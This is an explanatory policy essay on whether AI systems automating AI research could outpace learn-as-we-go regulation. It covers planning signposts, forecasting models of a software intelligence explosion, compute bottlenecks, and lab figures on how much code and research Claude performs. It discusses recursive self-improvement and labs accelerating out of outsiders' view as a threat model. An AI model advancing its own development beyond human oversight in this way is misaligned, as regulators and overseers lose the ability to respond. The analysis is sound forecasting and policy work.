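# Signs that AI is speeding up its own development, and when they should end learn-as-we-go regulation

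## What does learn-as-we-go regulation assume about AI progress?

Under learn-as-we-go regulation, lawmakers start with light or provisional rules for a new technology and tighten them as they see evidence of harm or new capability. This suits technologies that nobody understands well at first, because strict early rules would be mostly guesswork, and waiting for certainty may let the technology spread too far to change. Several governments have started regulating artificial intelligence (AI) this way.

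Learn-as-we-go regulation assumes that AI progresses slowly enough for someone to notice a change, work out what it means and bring a new rule into force before the technology has moved too far. This may stop being true if AI research is automated, meaning that AI systems take over the work of designing, building, testing and improving AI systems. If automation shortens the time between generations of AI systems, a regulator may still be studying one generation when the next arrives. That is the reason to look for measurable signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to decide beforehand which of them should make governments stop waiting for evidence.

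California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2025, is a clear example of this approach. Rather than licensing AI models, it requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it has a state department recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. Testing before release can also fit this approach. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan described a rumored US executive order on voluntary pre-release evaluations as a fairly mild measure that, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities.

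Rules of this kind are limited by the quality of the evidence they bring in. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The report found that the early transparency laws do not focus on indicators of automated AI research. Outsiders learn about such research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

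### Four claims in one assumption

Learn-as-we-go regulation assumes that AI capabilities grow slowly and visibly enough for institutions to respond between one step and the next. This gradual-progress assumption is made up of four claims, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

- Steps are small. Each generation of systems does somewhat more than the last, so that rules written for one still roughly fit the next.
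- Steps are visible from outside. Regulators and independent researchers can see what the best systems do soon after those systems exist.
- Harms appear at small scale first. The early accidents are survivable, and people learn from them before a large one comes.
- Rules can change before the next step. A government's lead time, from noticing a sign to having an enforceable measure in place, is shorter than the gap between steps.

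Small steps in AI progress can still come too often for lawmakers to keep up. A government that needs two years to pass a law can keep up with generations of AI models that arrive three years apart, but if they arrive every four months, the law will be six generations behind when it takes effect. A large step may do no damage if everyone can anticipate it.

Outsiders already have an incomplete view of AI progress. Toner and colleagues note that researchers at the leading companies often work with new models before the public gets them. Faster research could widen the gap between what companies have and what they release. In the workshop's most worrying scenario, AI research speeds up enormously inside the companies, and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world.

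### How planners test an assumption

Military planners have a method for plans that depend on uncertain beliefs. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, developed it for the Army around the end of the Cold War, when extrapolating from trends had stopped working well. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the steps. Planners first list the assertions about the future that a plan relies on. They then pick out the ones that matter and could fail, choose warning signs for them, and decide what to do now.

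An assumption matters, in their sense, when the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption were false. Dewar's later book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), calls such assumptions "load-bearing". One Army plan assumed that American forces would fight alongside allies. The Army cared a great deal about allies, but it would have operated in much the same way without them, so the assumption bore little load. The plan also assumed that American long-range weapons would work against the enemy, and if they didn't, the whole concept would be at risk.

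An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period, even an unlikely one, would make it fail. In Dewar's example, a plan for a dinner for two assumes that the other person is free that evening, which is fairly safe for a spouse's birthday but less so for a first date.

A signpost is an event or measurement that shows a vulnerable assumption is failing or about to fail. If you plan to eat dinner on a restaurant patio, a forecast of rain is a signpost. In the 1980s, the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The investment made sense only if gas prices held up, which they did partly because Western Europe informally capped the Soviet share of its market at 35 percent. A political thaw could end that cap, so Shell's planners watched for one and named the Soviet politicians who might lead it, including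 Mikhail Gorbachev.

Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, but admitted that they are often ambiguous. For example, a single United Nations peacekeeping mission is weak evidence against the assumption that the United States will remain the world's policeman, so planners have to judge how many missions would be enough. A signpost becomes a threshold when planners give it a number and state what action they will take when that number is reached. Planners also develop shaping actions, which help keep an assumption true (repairing the unreliable car before Friday), and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure (asking now whether the neighbor would lend a car).

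The assumption that AI progress will be gradual is load-bearing for learn-as-we-go regulation, because waiting for evidence makes no sense if the evidence will come too late. The assumption also looks vulnerable. Participants in the Georgetown workshop disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is, but Toner and colleagues report broad agreement that one is possible and warrants preparation now. That is enough to meet Dewar's test for a vulnerable assumption.

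### The case for gradual change

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" for technologies like electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy too. They argue that a new capability affects society only after a long series of causal steps, most of which happen at human speed.

They divide the chain into four stages. Developers improve the underlying models, companies build products on them, individuals start to use the products, and finally organizations, laws and whole industries adapt. This last stage takes decades. Factory owners who first bought electric generators used them as drop-in replacements for the central steam engine, and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, once owners had rebuilt factories around the assembly line, with power delivered wherever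 a machine needed it and new ways of hiring and training workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is slowed in the same way. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Regulation and failures of coordination slow adoption further. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although its drawbacks are well known. Many limits also lie outside the AI system. A new medicine can take 10 to 15 years, largely because of clinical trials, and a more capable model does not make patients respond sooner.

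The argument does not require capabilities to grow slowly. The guide says that impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against the thesis. The argument therefore supports the claims that harms build up slowly enough to correct and that lawmakers will have time to act, but it lends little support to the claims that steps are small and visible. On this view, policy should focus on the point where people deploy AI and should build resilience, meaning defenses across society that work against many kinds of misuse. Restrictions on what companies may release, if imposed before anyone has demonstrated harm, need a stronger justification. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, adds that the argument leaves room for laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labor displacement.

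Slow diffusion offers less protection in two cases. Kapoor and Narayanan concede one of them, misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. For misuse they therefore rely on a separate argument about whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more and whether governments invest in defense.

The other is the AI companies. Their staff know the models better than any customer does, and they develop and test them partly on their own research work. This makes AI companies the organizations most likely to avoid a delay like the forty years it took to rebuild factories.

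Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out that self-improving AI could upset their thesis. In their 2025 guide, they argue that the framework would survive even this, because the outside limits would remain, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. Narayanan stated the caveat more prominently in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul. He said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He also argued that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Still, Narayanan, the leading gradualist, now agrees with people who worry about sudden acceleration that recursive self-improvement is the event to watch.

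### Automating AI research

In AI research, research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble data. AI has mostly taken on engineering work, increasingly in the form of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop said he used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

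In recursive self-improvement, the far end of this development, AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human work, and each generation speeds up the next. People use the phrase loosely. Narayanan observes that a company might mean only that a model proposed many small changes to its own design and that software tested them and kept the ones that worked, which researchers have been doing in some form for years. The phrase can also mean that AI replaces the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. Companies could truthfully announce recursive self-improvement in the modest sense long before anyone had achieved it in this stronger sense.

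### Four speeds that are easy to confuse

Reports that AI makes research "ten times faster" may refer to any of four quantities.

Speed on one task is how much faster a particular job gets done with AI than without it. A machine learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies one person's research output in a given time, counting the parts of the job where AI does not help. Research speedup is the factor by which AI multiplies the pace of a lab's whole research effort, with computing power held fixed. The pace of capability growth is how fast AI systems improve from all causes, including buying more chips.

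AI can speed up coding far more than it speeds up a whole project. Suppose a researcher spends a third of the working day writing code, roughly the share Narayanan gives for software engineers, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. A project that used to take 30 hours included ten hours of coding, which now take one. The project now takes 21 hours of the researcher's time, so the uplift is 30 divided by 21, or about 1.4.

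Suppose also that each project needs 30 hours of experiments on the lab's computers, and that these experiments run no faster than before and cannot start until the researcher's work is done. The total time per project falls from 60 hours to 51, so research goes about 1.18 times as fast. Now suppose that half of each year's improvement in the lab's systems comes from research and half from buying more computing power. Because only the research half speeds up, capability grows about 9 percent faster than it would have. The table also shows a second case, in which AI speeds up 90 percent of the researcher's work tenfold.

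| Quantity | AI speeds up a third of the researcher's work | AI speeds up 90 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the affected tasks | 10 times | 10 times |
| Researcher uplift | 1.4 times | 5.3 times |
| Research speedup | 1.18 times | 1.7 times |
| Pace of capability growth | 1.09 times | 1.3 times |

The uplift row uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If *p* is one third, the result can't exceed 1.5, however large *s* becomes. Making the coding a hundred times faster instead of ten times raises the uplift only from 1.43 to 1.49. AI as Normal Technology argued in an August 2026 essay that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain in research, even a hundredfold gain on the parts that suit AI would speed up overall progress only a little.

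Real labs run many projects at once, and a researcher with more free time may choose better experiments and so get more out of the same computers. In Epoch AI's 2024 interview study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, some researchers described their work in ways that suggested sufficiently good agents could take over half of their hours. One participant cautioned that the effect on research overall might be much larger or much smaller than the number of hours implies.

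Both columns of the table also start from the same tenfold speedup on some research tasks. A regulator who knew only that figure could not tell which of the two labs was reporting it. The labs differ in how much of the work AI has taken over, and that share can keep rising after speedups on individual tasks stop attracting attention.

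## How could AI that does AI research break that assumption?

An AI lab can improve its systems by using more computing power or by writing better software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including a model's design, the training method, the choice of data and the tools around the finished model. Adding computing power takes time because it requires chip factories, electricity and a lot of money. Better software comes mostly from research. If AI systems did that research, a lab could make faster progress with the chips it already owned, without building anything that outsiders might notice.

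*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines this possibility. Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for a period in which software improves faster and faster while the amount of hardware stays the same.

### The feedback loop

The loop starts when an AI system can do every part of software research as well as a lab's staff. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the lab can use the same chips to run many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the hardware for training a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

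The first copies may work slowly. If a system needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

The copies look for better software. When they find a way to run the same system on half the computing power, the lab can run twice as many copies to work on the next improvement. None of these steps requires a brilliant insight or a new kind of chip.

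*When AI builds itself* (2026), by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes how close the company has come to this. Its employees wrote all their own code until 2023. Chatbots then supplied short snippets, agents began to edit whole files, and by 2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. The next stage on Anthropic's timeline, which is undated, is agents that build and train new models themselves. Anthropic also argues that AI seldom advances through great insights. Researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and a system with little originality could do much of that.

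A loop like this can still slow down, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last.

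Now suppose that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the previous one. In theory, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Real progress would hit some physical limit first, but nobody knows how far off that limit is.

### The returns to research

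Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, or *r*. This is the number of times software doubles in quality each time the cumulative research on it doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the cumulative research makes software four times as good. Software is twice as good when AI can do twice as much useful thinking on the same chips, either because more copies run on them or because each copy is more capable.

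In symbols, the software level *S* is proportional to *R*^*r*, where *R* is cumulative research. The time each doubling takes follows from this in three steps.

- For *S* to double, *R* must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The new research needed for each doubling therefore also grows by 2^(1/*r*) from one doubling to the next.
- With research fully automated and computing power fixed, the AI workforce is proportional to *S*, so it doubles each time software doubles.
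- The time for a doubling is the work divided by the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

Software keeps doubling at a constant rate if *r* = 1, and progress accelerates above that value and slows below it. Each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last at *r* = 1.2, and about 1.35 times as long at *r* = 0.7. The table shows what happens if the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

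| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3 months |

People in this debate call any value of *r* below 1 a "fizzle", but software can still improve quickly in that case. At *r* = 0.7, it improves 32-fold in ten months before the slowdown becomes severe. Forethought thinks leading AI systems were improving by roughly that much per year at the time of writing, counting new hardware as well as software.

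The one-month starting point is a guess. Forethought estimated that software was doubling about every six months in early 2025, and supposed that a very large automated workforce might cut this to a month or two.

### Estimates of r

Most of Forethought's data come from Epoch AI, which compared how fast algorithms improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers grew. For image recognition, Epoch's median estimate of *r* is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for how efficiently programs that learn by trial and error use data, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

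Forethought also made a cruder estimate for algorithms of every kind. The typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year over several decades, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year, which suggests an *r* of about 4. Forethought warned readers not to rely on this estimate.

Forethought then adjusted the figures by judgment. Epoch's estimates measure how efficiently a lab can train a system to a fixed standard, so they miss both techniques applied after training and entirely new abilities. Forethought believed each omission might justify up to doubling *r*, and its best guess was 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and bigger computers may have made many of the discoveries possible, so Forethought lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware.

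The tipping point is well inside that range, and the adjustments are as large as the differences they are supposed to settle. The estimates are good evidence against ruling out an explosion, but they don't show that one is likely.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, find further problems. They made new estimates of *r* from counts of published papers and got central values above 1 for computer vision, trial-and-error learning and language models, but they don't put much trust in these figures. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as a computer vision technique that made today's language models easier to train. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume steady progress. They also point out that economists devised the underlying equation for whole economies,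 where research grows by a few percent a year, whereas an automated lab might increase its research effort a thousandfold.

The formula also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers is equivalent to making each one twice as good, but nobody has much evidence on how to convert one into the other. Ho and Whitfill say that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little.

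### Experiments need computing power

An AI researcher with a new idea has to test it by training a model, which takes chips. If a lab multiplied its researchers without buying more chips, they would face long queues to use its computers.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has a rule of thumb for this. It appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), an essay about a Claude model named Mythos:

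pace of software research = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor means how fast the lab's people work, and compute means the computing power for experiments. Doubling both doubles the pace, but doubling labor alone raises it by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the pace through labor alone, a lab needs 2^(1/0.55) times the labor, or about 3.5 times. Doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole takes about 5.3 times the labor, because Greenblatt attributes a third of that progress to bigger training runs, which extra labor does not speed up.

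The exponents are an informed guess. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor too, and expects the rule to hold only up to increases of about thirtyfold. The rule applies when people work faster. Hiring more people helps less because they get in each other's way.

The labor exponent also affects the feedback loop. If computing power is fixed, better software increases only the labor part of the research input. Then *r* multiplied by the labor exponent has to exceed 1, where *r* is the value measured while both inputs were growing.

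| Labor exponent | Labor needed to double the pace | *r* needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.4 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 times | 1.8 |
| 0.33 | 8 times | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 10 times | 3.3 |

Applying Greenblatt's exponent to Forethought's uncorrected range of 1 to 4 gives 0.55 to 2.2, close to the 0.5 to 2 that Forethought reached by judgment. Ho and Whitfill use an exponent of one third because labs appear to spend about two thirds of their research money on computing. This exponent puts all their central estimates of *r* below 1.

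One of those estimates is based on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022, and its staff about 2.3-fold. With computing weighted two thirds and staff one third, its research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the software efficiency of language models improved about threefold a year. That makes *r* slightly less than 1, and the correction for fixed computing power lowers it to about 0.32. Each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the last, so an explosion would end almost immediately.

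Forethought answers that when software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips, so the supply of experiments grows along with the supply of researchers. If that is right, *r* needs little or no correction.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Under Greenblatt's rule, adding labor can raise the pace without limit. Economists often use a more general formula in which one input can become a bottleneck. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes a rule like Greenblatt's. Below 1, the scarce input sets a ceiling on the pace. If labor and compute carry equal weight, unlimited labor can multiply the pace by at most 2^(*e*/(1 − *e*)), where *e* is the elasticity.

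| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible pace, with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1.00 | no limit |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against an explosion. One study of US manufacturing estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital. If the elasticity in AI research is similar, an explosion would stall before software efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument and calculates that research could never go more than about six times as fast as today. Economists' other estimates imply limits between about 2 and 100 times today's speed.

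Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. In the manufacturing studies, the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an automated lab would change it by many powers of ten. The studies counted extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. They also tended to cover periods too short for firms to reorganize production around the new mix of inputs. Long-run estimates are closer to 1, and an automated lab might reorganize within weeks.

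It also questions whether the low ceilings are believable. At an elasticity of 0.7, an unlimited supply of the best possible researchers could make progress only six times as fast, even though they could drop bad experiments early, catch bugs before wasting a run and learn more from small tests. Forethought therefore expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a limited supply of chips would hardly slow the early part of an explosion but might well stop it later. The note's guess is a 10 to 40 percent chance of software progress worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, without new hardware, and far less progress than that would overwhelm a legislature.

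In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a lab with today's computing power but fewer researchers and much less working time. Anyone who expects this lab to discover much less should also expect a lab with many more and faster researchers to discover much more. The thought experiment is effective against the view that labor hardly matters. It is weaker evidence about how far the gains would continue, because labor could be scarce at today's level but plentiful at a hundred times that level.

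*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity in AI labs from data on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, and the labs bought much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from the size of that response. An elasticity that high would mean that labor can easily replace chips.

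They then repeated the analysis, assuming that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the lab's biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

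We can't tell from the data which of these two answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

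So the dispute is about how much a lab can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which supports Forethought's view. Forethought adds that software progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't show that progress would continue on a fixed stock of chips, because labs were buying more of them throughout the decade.

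*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further than Epoch AI. It assumes that experimental computing power is the only input to software progress, partly because this keeps the mathematics simple. On that assumption, even a large number of AI researchers would not speed up software progress.

Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments than keep reanalyzing weak data. One could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers, or test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has begun to measure the returns to human effort. In a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, it found that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labor. Such measurements avoid the problem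 of counting papers, but results from a small model are little evidence of whether the improvements carry over to large ones.

### The tasks AI can't do

The calculations so far assume that AI can do all of the research. If people still have to do part of it, Amdahl's law limits the gain. Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people still do 5 percent of the work and AI does the rest instantly, researchers become at most 20 times as productive, or 11 times if people do 9 percent.

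The limit rises steeply as people do a smaller share of the work. The next table assumes that AI works 25 times as fast as people on the tasks it can do. The last column applies Greenblatt's rule, with computing power held fixed.

| Share of research work done by AI | Researcher uplift | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 7.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 95% | 11 times | 3.8 times |
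| 99% | 20 times | 5.2 times |
| 100% | 25 times | 5.9 times |

When AI does half of the work, research runs only 1.4 times as fast, which outsiders could easily miss. Most of the acceleration comes later, so a regulator who waits to see faster progress will act only when a lab's research is already largely automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests that planners should revise any assumption of slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than 50 percent of AI research. By these figures, that would be early enough to be useful.

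The human share may not shrink so smoothly. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of work that AI cannot yet do. Research might then go very fast with people still central to it. Anthropic expects code review to become one such bottleneck soon, when AI writes code faster than its staff can check it. It also concedes that scaling up today's methods might not produce the judgment of a great researcher, but points out that earlier models failed at things like explaining jokes and later ones learned to do them.

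Evidence may not settle this disagreement in time, partly because nobody can distinguish a bottleneck that hasn't been reached yet from one that doesn't exist. At the Georgetown workshop, Toner and colleagues also found that both sides could explain away facts that didn't fit their views. When models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a basic limit, while others saw poor software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automated more tasks, the first group replied that these were the easy ones.

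### Training time and data

Even with excellent ideas, a lab has to train the next model, and the largest training runs have taken months. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because a lab can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, the lab can train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. Labs can also keep improving a model after its main training, and those improvements take much less time.

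Long training runs give regulators only limited reassurance, because research progress can build up during each run. Suppose research doubles the quality of software every month but each training run takes three months. New generations then arrive only four times a year, and each is eight times as good as the last. The public would see fewer but larger changes, and the assumption that steps are small would fail.

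Training data could also run short. Past progress relied on exponential growth in data, which can't continue indefinitely. Forethought replies that software progress consists of getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data, so an explosion wouldn't need a growing supply of data. That reply is weaker if most past improvements came from better data, as Ho and Whitfill think possible, because research on algorithms alone would then achieve less than the historical trend suggests.

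### Would automation only maintain the present pace?

Labs already need more research input each year to keep progress steady. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI needed 3.2 times as much every year to keep its software improving threefold a year. It can't go on more than doubling its staff every year. AI might only make up for the slower hiring, in which case researchers would report enormous productivity gains while progress continued at its old speed.

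This objection is serious while automation is partial. If a lab stopped hiring, its researchers would have to become about 2.3 times as productive every year just to make up for the lost growth in staff. A lab could therefore report high uplift even if its progress were not accelerating at all.

The objection becomes much weaker once automation is complete, because the AI workforce grows with both the number of chips and the quality of the software. With OpenAI's computing power growing 3.7-fold a year and software improving threefold, the number of AI researchers it could run would grow about 11-fold a year, far faster than any company can hire. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* likewise finds that software progress would speed up even without an explosion if computing power kept growing at a constant rate.

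In Ho and Whitfill's equation, with their pessimistic numbers, full automation and continued growth in computing power eventually lead software to improve at a steady rate of about sixfold a year instead of threefold. This leaves out the initial jump when the automated workforce first starts work. There is no runaway acceleration in this case, but over two years software improves about 38-fold instead of ninefold.

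When computing power is growing, anyone who measures only AI's contribution can also underestimate how much research has sped up. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who infers researchers' productivity gains from the amount of code a lab writes, considers a lab whose computing power grows eightfold in two years while its researchers become 3.52 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, its research would run 5.1 times as fast, but a test that counted only the contribution of AI labor would show a doubling. Capabilities would improve less than fivefold in speed because some of the increase would go into finding harder ideas, but a regulator would have to deal with all of the remaining increase.

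### Which values would end gradual progress?

The usual tipping point, *r* = 1, is too high for judging whether regulators can keep up. A better measure is how much software improves in the time it takes to pass a law. At the six-month doubling time that Forethought estimated for early 2025, software improves 16-fold in two years.

With research fully automated and computing power fixed, software would beat that figure at surprisingly low returns. After the correction for fixed computing power, *r* needs to exceed only about 0.44 if the first doubling takes one month, or about 0.64 if it takes three. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software improves about 180-fold in two years, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought's corrected range of 0.5 to 2 is entirely above 0.44. Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 is below it and would give only an eightfold improvement,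 though that assumes the lab buys no more chips.

Above *r* = 1, shortening the legislative process helps very little. At *r* = 1.2, if the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold improvement takes about six months, so a government that took a year to act would still be too late.

Partial automation could also make rules arrive too late. By Greenblatt's rule, software research goes twice as fast once researchers are 3.5 times as productive, which would happen if AI did about three quarters of their work at 25 times human speed. If that halved the time between AI generations, a legislature that used to fall two generations behind while passing a law would fall four behind.

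## How much of the labs' code and experiments does AI now produce?

A lab can measure its activity more easily than its progress. It records who or what wrote each change to its code, and it logs every agent session and experiment. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish totals from these records. The totals have grown very quickly, but a lab can double its code or experiments without doubling its discoveries, so using the totals as signposts requires knowing exactly what they include.

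### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more. *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, attributes the difference to scripts and experimental code, which only the higher figure includes.

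Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative. Its system for crediting lines to Claude misses some that Claude wrote, and the uncredited lines include files that other software generated.

The volume of code has also grown. Kwa gives the recent quarterly figures for lines merged per contributor (anyone who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months).

| Period | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 |
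|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 times |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 times |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |

Anthropic describes the baseline inconsistently. The introduction to its report compares 2026 with "2021-2025", while the body compares it with 2024 and adds that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. A 2024 baseline is therefore about the same as one covering all four years. Including 2025, when output was already climbing, would raise the baseline a little, so an eightfold increase would mean more code. I think 2024 is the safer reading because the body is more specific.

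Together, the share and volume figures suggest that Claude actually writes well over 80 percent of the code. If people had typed a fifth of the code in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor would have written 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024. That is hard to believe when one of the company's employees reported writing no code for about five months.

### Shares near 100 percent

Once AI writes nearly all of a lab's code, the share can't rise much further, whatever happens to the lab's research.

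The share of a lab's code that AI writes doesn't show how much the lab's output has grown. At two hypothetical labs, each engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand. At the first lab, agents now write 95 of the 100 lines. At the second, engineers still write 100 lines and agents add 1,900 more per engineer. Both labs can truthfully say that AI writes 95 percent of their code, but the first produces no more code than before and the second produces twenty times as much. If the second lab's agents then became five times as productive, AI's share would rise only from 95 to 99 percent.

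Something like this has already happened at Anthropic. Kwa notes that AI was already writing most of the company's code when output stood at 2.5 times the baseline. Output then more than tripled in two quarters, while AI's share of the code can't have doubled because it was already above half. The share was a useful indicator in 2025, when it rose from a few percent to a majority, but it is much less useful now.

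Code volume has no such ceiling, but it is a poor measure of what the code achieves. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Code volume is also growing rapidly outside the AI labs. GitHub, the platform that stores most of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year.

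*Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), an essay on AI and research productivity, cites a study in which AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of software releases. The essay adds that even a release is often an intermediate step, so the effect on new products and features may be smaller still.

### The 26 percent of research that Claude leads

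Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, including work other than coding. In August, Claude led about 26 percent of that research and development.

Here, "led" means that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people still supervise it, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. This is one of the upper levels on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration, to full autonomy. Claude worked with full autonomy on none of the tasks Anthropic measured, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90 percent of the work.

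According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

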